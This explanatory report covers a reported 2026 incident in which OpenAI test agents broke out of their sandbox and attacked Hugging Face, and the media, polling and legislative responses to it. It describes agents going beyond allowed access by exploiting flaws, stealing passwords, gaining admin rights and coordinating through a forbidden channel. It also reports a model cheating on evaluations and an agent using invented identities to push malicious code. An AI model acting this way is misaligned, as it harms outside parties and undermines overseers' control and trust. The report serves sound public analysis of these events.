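OpenAI's post did not use the phrase "went rogue", but headlines beginning "OpenAI says" made it seem like the company's own confession. Most readers know that such headlines usually paraphrase, but these misled critics too. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, complained in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the companies were in effect saying "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame".

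He was more accurate about the blame. In OpenAI's account of the attack, the models "identified", "inferred" and "searched", while the company's staff appear mainly when they discover or repair something. The post mentions the reduced safeguards three times, but only once with "we" as the subject. In its August account, OpenAI used language closer to that of the headlines, writing of "dangerous actions that no human directed" and calling the event a "warning shot". By September, Ortutay was referring to what companies "have described as" their agents going rogue.

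### The case against the label

Several security specialists think the word "rogue" hides ordinary carelessness. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, called it "a convenient framing" that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look unstoppable. She said basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the intrusion. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, also told Ortutay that the incident was negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue.

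"Perfectly prevented" is a strong claim, since the agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory that routine patching could not have closed. But the August reports support Khlaaf on two points. OpenAI could have run its monitors on the test, and kept agents away from a service they all shared, without knowing about the flaw.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", and that they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI's investigation partly supports this. The company had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the habit carried over to tasks where it had not allowed communication. "Exactly" is therefore too strong, because OpenAI did not intend the behaviour its training produced. People who worry about rogue AI are mostly worried about this kind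 of unintended result of training.

The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the idea that a model could intend anything. He says the model only wrote a plan, which the harness carried out. The test's designers had already found that models often broke into a program through a weakness other than the one supplied. Newport takes this as a sign that models are unpredictable, and blames the incident on "sloppiness" at OpenAI rather than a rogue agent or a surprising new ability. He cites a Financial Times report that the company had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

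Newport wrote before the August reports, and he describes one harness following one odd plan. His account does not cover agents from separate tests finding one another, sharing stolen passwords and dividing up the work. His point about malice still holds, but the claim that nothing surprising happened looks much weaker.

Those reports set off a second argument, this one about language. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the events as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations", and according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s viral post about the Hugging Face hack sparks debate*, he named two important agents Philip and Alexander. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, replied that such language distracts from OpenAI's failures, and that even "thinking" and "wanting" can imply that AI is sentient. She also objected to calling commercial companies "labs", which makes them sound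 neutral. The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* made a similar complaint about shifting responsibility. *Rogue AI aren’t science fiction anymore*, in The Verge's newsletter The Stepback, described an agent that "went rogue".

In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio objects on more technical grounds that the "1,200 agents" were nearly all one model, run over and over. About 95 per cent of them used OpenAI's research model. Similar plans from so many copies are therefore less remarkable than similar plans from 1,200 people would be. This is a useful correction to the civilisation story, but copies of one model can still divide up an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

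Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) gives journalists practical advice. Its columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, compares the agents to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, which nobody would call escaping containment. The comparison is awkward because a child does have intentions, and she credits this one with "a ton of motivation". She makes a stronger case by citing guidance the Associated Press issued in September, which the AP's own July headlines would not have fully met. The AP told reporters that AI systems do not think, feel, want or understand, and advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

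That advice is hard to follow. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios (*Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, 2026) that it was "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without using human-like language. He then compared the agents to a whole class breaking into a teacher's office to rewrite its answers. A reporter could replace "the agent wanted the answers" with "the agent's written reasoning named the answers as its objective", but few would do so throughout an article.

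### Criti-hype

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, accepts that the intrusion was real but thinks OpenAI told the story to its own advantage. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Klonick (2026) borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel. It means criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its product and so unintentionally advertises it, as when a campaigner warns that a chatbot will soon outwit humanity.

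Klonick finds the same pattern in OpenAI's post. OpenAI described its models as so capable and persistent that they broke out. She thinks this made the apology also serve as an advertisement while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also added Hugging Face, which the models had attacked, to a programme that gives security teams access to its models' hacking skills. OpenAI ended the post by inviting other defenders to apply.

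Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, wrote that the story was "a little too clean" and made both companies look great. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, told Straight Arrow that the announcement was primarily publicity and secondarily an admission of fault. He wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers rather than a marketing team would have drafted his press release.

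Klonick defines criti-hype as something critics do, but she stretches the term to cover a company's account of its own failure. That seems reasonable, because the effect on a reader is much the same. But a company can profit from a true claim. The evidence for whether the agents broke into Hugging Face by themselves is in logs and transcripts, which Hugging Face and METR also examined. The publicity also brought OpenAI criticism. Hiru News' *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched unprecedented cyber attack*, a reprint of the BBC's report, quotes the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, who thought OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic by demonstrating its skills. He added that the hack showed the company was "not capable of safely deploying their own technology".

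Klonick worries that OpenAI's version of the breach will steer lawmakers towards a kill switch and away from rules for firms that cut corners, though she does not claim that OpenAI staged the breach. A bad choice of regulation could last, because regulatory systems are expensive to replace. Her example is the cookie notice, which websites still display although it does little good.

She concludes that the models got out because "someone left the door open". That was unfair on the evidence available in July, since the agents had exploited a flaw that nobody knew about. It became fairer in August, when OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the break-in.

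### An assigned goal can still be dangerous

Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, told Live Science in July that he was wary of the phrase "rogue AI" because the models had not developed "their own agenda". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees with nearly everything Buckley said about the facts, but in *Going rogue* he calls the conclusion "deeply misleading".

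He relies on an old thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser. Somebody tells an extremely capable AI to make as many paperclips as it can. It gathers money, materials and computing power because these help it make paperclips, and it stops people from switching it off because that would end production. Eventually it turns everything into paperclips, including the people. The AI never changes its original goal. It does harm by pursuing what researchers call instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any purpose.

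By Buckley's definition, this AI "didn't go rogue" either. Häggström argues that the phrase therefore doesn't mean there is no need to worry. The July agents fit his description on a small scale. They collected passwords, administrator rights and internet access, none of which was the test's answer. This is a good argument against being reassured that the agents stuck to their task, but it is a weaker defence of the headlines, because most people who read "rogue" will imagine a rebellion. The thought experiment also assumes an AI far more capable than any involved in July.

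Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* is less patient with the sceptics. Its author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answers three arguments from the social network Bluesky. Some people called the hack a marketing stunt. He replies that OpenAI's models had attacked a partner and drawn in law enforcement, a risk no publicity could justify. Others argued that software has no intentions. He replies that the models are still "trained to achieve objectives" and go to increasing lengths to do so. The third argument was that the models were imitating hackers and science fiction in their training text. He thinks that would be more worrying, because the stories would be self-fulfilling.

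These replies answer the people he quotes but not Khlaaf or Guerrero-Saade, who never denied that the attack happened or that it was serious, so "denialism" describes only part of the opposition. The column also overstates what the agents did. OpenAI's safety framework calls for a halt in development if a model can produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Platformer wrote that this seemed to have happened. The agents had found several such flaws, but in a package service and a website for AI models, which falls well short of many hardened critical systems.

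### What the two sides disagree about

Buckley and Häggström disagree about what "rogue" means. Buckley reserves the word for a system with its own agenda, while Häggström would apply the warning to one that pursues an assigned goal by unauthorised means. Without the word, they would describe the events of July in almost the same way. Other disagreements are about what the agents did and why, so dropping the word would not resolve them.

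One question is whether the agents kept to their assignment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Nolan in July that the AI "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal", which was then the common view among experts. But in August OpenAI reported that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering whatever might help the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The group's purpose still came from the test, so these agents had not adopted a new agenda, as rogue AIs do in films, but they had drifted from what OpenAI assigned them.

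People also disagree about whether the agents were following orders. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the AI "followed specific instructions" in its prompt. The prompt remains unpublished, but agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, which suggests they had not been told to do it. A later case is stronger evidence against this argument. Ahmed reports that at the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute said such deception had appeared "without specific prompting".

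People also disagree about whether the models or the test caused the trouble. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut attacks more than a hundredfold, which points towards the test. But Nolan reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's evaluations that METR could not confidently measure its abilities, which points towards the model. The two findings are compatible, because a model might cheat often but attack other people's computers only when somebody has removed the restraints.

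The intrusion needed both negligence and dangerous behaviour, so they are probably not rival explanations. Hugging Face would probably have been safe if the same models had been in a sealed and monitored sandbox, or if every agent in the leaky sandbox had behaved like the few that refused to join the attack. Each also makes the other worse. A company that expects its models to look for forbidden routes has more reason to watch them, so if the Financial Times report is right about the warnings, the models' known tendencies strengthen the case for negligence.

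The explanations conflict in their most extreme forms, which are that the models were too capable for any company to contain, and that their behaviour was irrelevant because competent engineers would have contained anything. Khlaaf comes near the second position when she says the models' autonomy "doesn't exist", though she could blame OpenAI without going that far.

Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, has warned of "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, business client and user each blame another. Ahmed applies the phrase to the summer's incidents. It fits the July incident poorly, because OpenAI built the models, ran the test and supplied the sandbox, so it could blame only the machine. Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI despite the "rogue" label. The danger Crawford describes would be greater if a customer's agent had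 done the damage.

### How often the press makes AI sound human

The headlines above are a few examples from an unusual week, so they are poor evidence about news coverage in general. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) provide the best measurement in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East.

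Software sorted the articles by topic and picked out 1,631 mainly about large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. A program that analyses grammar then found 2,188 sentences with such a model as the subject. Human coders judged whether each sentence presented the model as an agent that does something and whether the wording gave it a mind. For the second judgment, they used an existing dictionary of words about mental life. Agreement between coders was 0.76 for agency and 0.78 for mind, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are acceptable but slightly below the 0.8 that researchers commonly look for before drawing firm conclusions.

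Of the articles about language models, 45.5 per cent presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8 per cent described it as having something like a mind. Those roughly 144 articles made up 0.8 per cent of the whole collection, and none attributed emotions to a model. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that the practice varied by outlet but not by region. The New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP used it more than expected. Only about 6 per cent of the sentences explicitly denied that the model had agency.

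They also found that describing AI in human terms does not always promote the industry. Some reporters repeated a company's claims and others used familiar shorthand, but critics who called chatbots "bullshitters" gave them a human failing in order to attack them. Treating every such phrase as hype would mislabel those critics as promoters.

Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI*, a second study, looked directly at responsibility and found that articles in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal assigned it to society more often than to individuals. That may be natural in stories about jobs or schools, but the finding is less helpful for understanding the events of July, when the attack had a known source and the argument was about one company and its models.

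The news articles Nguyen and Wischnewski studied end in 2024, when most people knew language models as chatbots that answered questions, so writing that ChatGPT "acted" was largely a figure of speech. Agents in 2026 run commands on other people's computers. A reporter who makes one the subject of an active verb may simply be describing what happened, and a higher count of such sentences would no longer indicate exaggeration. A dictionary of words for thoughts and feelings could also miss "went rogue", which implies a motive without naming one. Both studies examined what journalists wrote, not what readers concluded. Testing whether "went rogue" leads people to blame OpenAI less would require an experiment that shows different readers the same story under different headlines.

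## The warning of an internet takeover and public opinion

In September 2026, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic and the company's chief executive each issued a warning. By the end of the month, at least five polling organisations had questioned Americans about AI. Their results give some idea of what the public thought of the summer's events, but it is much harder to tell from them whether those events changed anyone's mind.

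### A resignation and a forecast

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on September 8 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story.

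Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse them of faking it. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. His warning was more about reckless firms than a rebellious machine, although he did predict "superhuman systems that can hack anything".

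Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That estimate is one expert's judgment, and nobody can check it against past cases. His statement about the lack of a plan is firmer evidence, because he leads research on the problem.

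On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) wrote of his "worry" that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

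Amodei gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, in which he thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He argued that a more capable swarm with the same bad tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He also rejected the idea that the intrusion was one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

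The intrusion is good evidence about the agents' behaviour, since they attacked outsiders without being told to. "Fanatically devoted" is a slight exaggeration, as some agents refused to take part. The intrusion is much weaker evidence about the agents' ability, because getting from Hugging Face's servers to the whole internet would take many more steps. Amodei's argument depended on rapid progress making those steps possible.

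Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, noted that Amodei gave few specifics and found security specialists divided. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and compared it to a science-fiction plot whose author doesn't explain how it would happen. Numa Dhamani of iVerify asked what "take over" would mean in practice. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said swarms of AI agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Madduluri's claim is easier to defend than Amodei's, since an attack can do great damage without reaching most of the internet.

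The forecast will also be hard to score. Its window runs from March to September 2027, but it concerns what a swarm could do, so Amodei could still be right even if no swarm has taken over the internet by then. For a fair test, he would have to specify what share of which machines counts as a takeover, and somebody would have to measure agents' progress towards it on a closed network.

### A slowdown from the company in front

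Amodei used the forecast to argue for slowing the growth of AI's abilities. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, noted that this did not mean pausing or slowing the company's own training runs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei within hours and promised to give outside evaluators access too.

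Amodei thought the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believed an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he proposed laws that would include speed limits.

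In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not think the industry should police itself. A leading company could benefit from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind it. That is a good reason to have somebody else set the pace, but it does not affect whether the forecast is correct.

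### How the press shortened the forecast

Amodei's sentence contains a worry, the word "could", a range of dates and a condition about faster progress. A headline is too short to include all four, and different outlets left out different parts.

*Amodei* (2026), in the Swiss newspaper Corriere del Ticino, dropped the most from Amodei's warning. Its Italian headline, printed in quotation marks as his words, translates as "Within a year AI can take over the whole internet", but in the essay he was worried that a swarm "could be capable" of it. Franzen's headline kept "could" and the full range of dates, but his opening sentence put the danger "within half a year". *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) also gave only the early end of the range, "as soon as six months from now", which is accurate but leaves out that Amodei thought it might take a year.

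Some changes made the forecast less alarming. Ortutay reported possible damage of "billions of dollars", where Amodei had written "hundreds of billions". Franzen's opening sentence also replaced "the entire internet" with "computers across the internet", a milder and more believable claim.

The stories kept Amodei's main point, that he was afraid of what more capable agents might do soon. The main thing they left out was the uncertainty in his warning. Unlike the reports of July's intrusion, they could not mislead readers about what an AI had done, because what he feared had not happened yet.

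### What Americans told pollsters

The most alarming figures came from a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults in September. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 per cent were "almost certain" that it could. Another 22 per cent thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Harris voters were only somewhat more worried than Trump voters, at 70 per cent compared with 60 per cent.

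The word "terrified" is Landymore's own, and someone who sees a moderate chance of disaster may be frightened or may think about it as rarely as most people think about nuclear war. Pollsters also left respondents to decide what "moderate" means, so one person could mean 5 per cent and another 50.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, similarly found that 73 per cent of adults were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The phrase "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities, so a person could be somewhat concerned without thinking the threat likely.

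Quinnipiac's pollsters then asked which worried people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Of all the polls, this question came closest to asking about the film plot. It forced a choice, however, so the 52 per cent may fear agents as well. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on September 18, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible because CBS let people report more than one worry.

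The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans held this view. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

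One of those interviewed, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, brought up *The Terminator* while discussing human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and said, "People relate to that." But his greatest concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. If he is at all typical, people can cite a film as an example even when it isn't the source of their main fear.

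Polls differed on what people wanted done about AI. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development outright. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent wanted to slow down. CBS also found that people preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Some people who choose a pause over carrying on would probably choose to slow down if they could, so campaigners who cite the 48 per cent as firm support for a halt are relying partly on which options the question offered.

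AI companies have been accused of spreading fear to advertise their products, but only 26 per cent of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", but the other 74 per cent will include people with no opinion. People who take the warnings seriously don't necessarily trust those who issue them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

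### Whether the summer changed opinion

All five polls came after the July intrusion, so by themselves they cannot show how it affected opinion. That requires earlier polls that asked similar people the same question. Only some of the earlier figures that look suitable meet this condition.

| Subject | Earlier result | September 2026 | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 63% (Pew Research Center, February 2026) | 64% (Labow) | No, Pew also offered "not sure" |
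| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Yes |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 80% about AI in general (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) | 73% about human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | No |

The surveys in the first row are consistent with either no change or a large fall in the share of people who think AI is moving too fast, depending on what people who were unsure really thought. The earlier figure, 63 per cent, comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a survey of February 17 to 23. In that survey, 16 per cent of respondents chose "not sure", while AP-NORC's published answers account for almost all respondents without such a group. If Pew's unsure respondents had been made to choose, and had divided like everyone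 else, its figure would have been 63 out of 84, or 75 per cent, and the change to AP-NORC's 64 per cent would be a fall of 11 points. If none of them had chosen "too quickly", the change would be a rise of one point.

The two figures in the third row come from different questions. The March question covered concern about AI for any reason, including jobs and fake videos, while the September question was about human survival. This row is easier to misread as a seven-point fall in concern because both figures come from the same pollster. If anything, it is surprising that 73 per cent were concerned about something so extreme, and the table has no earlier figure for that question.

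Only the second row compares like with like. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's margin was about the same, the margin for the difference between the two polls is

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The measured change was a fall of two points. The true change probably lies between a fall of 6.7 points and a rise of 2.7, so a large rise is unlikely. The share expecting more good than harm was 34 per cent both times.

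The share of people expecting more harm than good had risen much more before then, from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. About seven of those 11 points match a fall in the share with no opinion. At the same rate, the figure would have reached 61 per cent by September, but the rise stopped during the months when agents were breaking into companies. Anyone comparing only April 2025 with September 2026 might think the rise happened over the summer, when it had ended by the spring.

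However, the question asks about people's day-to-day lives. A person could hear about Hugging Face, become much more afraid of rogue AI, and still expect AI to have the same effect on their own job and electricity bill. The result is decent evidence that the summer did not turn people against AI in general, but poor evidence about their fear of rogue AI.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026 and finds that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity grew from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44. Both groups lived through the same events and could have read the same headlines, so the events alone do not explain the difference. Liberals may have followed different news, or may have come to distrust AI companies and a president who opposes slowing them down. The three-year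 gap is also far too long to isolate the effect of one summer.

A second YouGov report, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026), is the main evidence against the view that opinion did not change. It draws on a poll of September 18 to 21, in which 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The quick rise in concern it reports could have begun in 2025, in July, or in the week of Coxon's resignation.

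Even a clear jump in September would have had several possible causes. In the first half of the month, Americans also learned about the RubyGems attack and the agents' use of public wikis. Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay followed within days of each other. To separate these causes, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about autonomous AI in June, August, and late September.

Polling from other countries doesn't isolate the effect of the summer's events either. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries in spring 2025, more than a year before the intrusion. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 50 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in South Korea. American polls are therefore a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. A repeat of the Pew survey would show whether concern has grown,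 even in countries where it was low.

### Experiments with films and headlines

An experiment can avoid the problem of timing because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter took this approach in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018), a study of whether science fiction affects American opinion on "killer robots", weapons that would select and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents of a ban had sometimes blamed films for the public's dislike of such weapons.

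Young and Carpenter asked people which films about frightening, armed AI they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. People who had seen more of the films were more opposed to the weapons. By itself, this is weak evidence that the films changed their opinions, since people who already distrust armed machines may be more likely to watch such films. In the experimental part of the study, some respondents had to think about popular culture before answering the questions about weapons. Among heavy viewers, this strengthened the link between films and opposition.

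The finding supports a modest version of the claim that films influence opinion. A reminder seems to bring a familiar story to mind, which then affects people's answers. The study did not show people a film and track their opinions over time, so it cannot establish whether films created the opposition or how long the reminder's effect lasted. It was also about weapons that governments might choose to buy, which people can oppose without believing that a program will escape across the internet.

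The press gave Americans many reminders of rogue AI in 2026. The Associated Press compared July's events to science fiction, and Quinnipiac opened its September announcement by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". That phrase was in the press release, not in the published wording of the question, so there is no sign that it affected the answers. But if reminders affect answers, pollsters who ask about extinction just after asking about rogue agents could get a higher result even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

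Critics of AI companies often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage AI is already doing, such as discrimination by biased systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis later. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

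The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which was considerably higher to begin with. Among survey respondents, one kind of worry does not seem to displace the other. Quinnipiac's result fits this, as most people were concerned about human survival but a majority worried more about what other people would do with AI.

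This makes it plausible that the coverage in July and September increased fear of an AI catastrophe. However, the experiments measured answers given soon after reading, and such effects can fade. Hundreds of these headlines over a summer could have a larger effect, or people could grow tired of them.

The experiments also leave much of the critics' argument unrefuted. A survey respondent can be very concerned about five things at once, but a congressional committee that spends a month on runaway agents has a month less for biased hiring software, and newspapers have limited front-page space. Testing whether extinction warnings crowd out other problems in government would require records of hearings, staff time and bills from before and after the warnings.

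## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival political responses

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, 2026, Congress had passed no law on AI models that escape their developers' control. But California and the European Union already had rules on the subject, and several members of Congress had bills ready or nearly ready. The text they wrote before the disclosure was not a result of the intrusion.

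### What existed before the intrusion

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 was in force at the time of the July intrusion but probably did not require OpenAI to report it, because nobody was injured.

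The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is broader. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, must assess their most capable models for loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal evaluation programme. The dangers it listed included loss of control. The bill had not reached a vote when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

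President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, was voluntary for developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), federal agencies had until August 1 to design a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. The order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, wrote that Trump had put off signing a broader version on May 21, reportedly after calls from technology industry leaders. But Lawfare found the final text nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22, so any scaling back was either slight or already done by that date.

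Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls led to a shutdown, although the law behind them was meant for something else. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June.

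The idea of a compulsory off switch was older still. California's legislature put one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### A bill dated July 13

The AI Kill Switch Act has one sponsor from each party in the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. They introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a press report on Lieu's website, presents the bill as a response to that disclosure. But the website's copy of the bill, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a drafting stamp from the afternoon of July 13. Hugging Face did not announce the breach until July 16, and nobody outside the companies is known to have heard of it before then.

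Lieu and Moran kept the main provisions of the July 13 draft when they introduced the bill ten days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the introduced version as having the same size thresholds, reporting deadline and exemption for testing.

The sponsors gave a second reason for the bill that fits the dates better. They complained in their announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The department did so a month before the date on the bill's drafting stamp. Moran had also introduced a bill in June on reporting AI incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

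### What the bill would require

The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It imposes duties on companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill to major developers and systems builders.

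That threshold is ambiguous. If "such technology" means one particular model, a company's newest and most capable system would be exempt, because a model launched this year earned nothing last year. If it means all of a company's systems above the computing threshold, OpenAI and Anthropic easily qualify. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), could settle the question, because the bill has it update the definitions every year.

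Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or restoring an earlier version. It would have to take account of any disruption to critical infrastructure.

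The homeland security secretary could order any of the four actions after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown would not destroy the model. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, 25 days of penalties would equal a year's revenue for a company that only just met the revenue threshold. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

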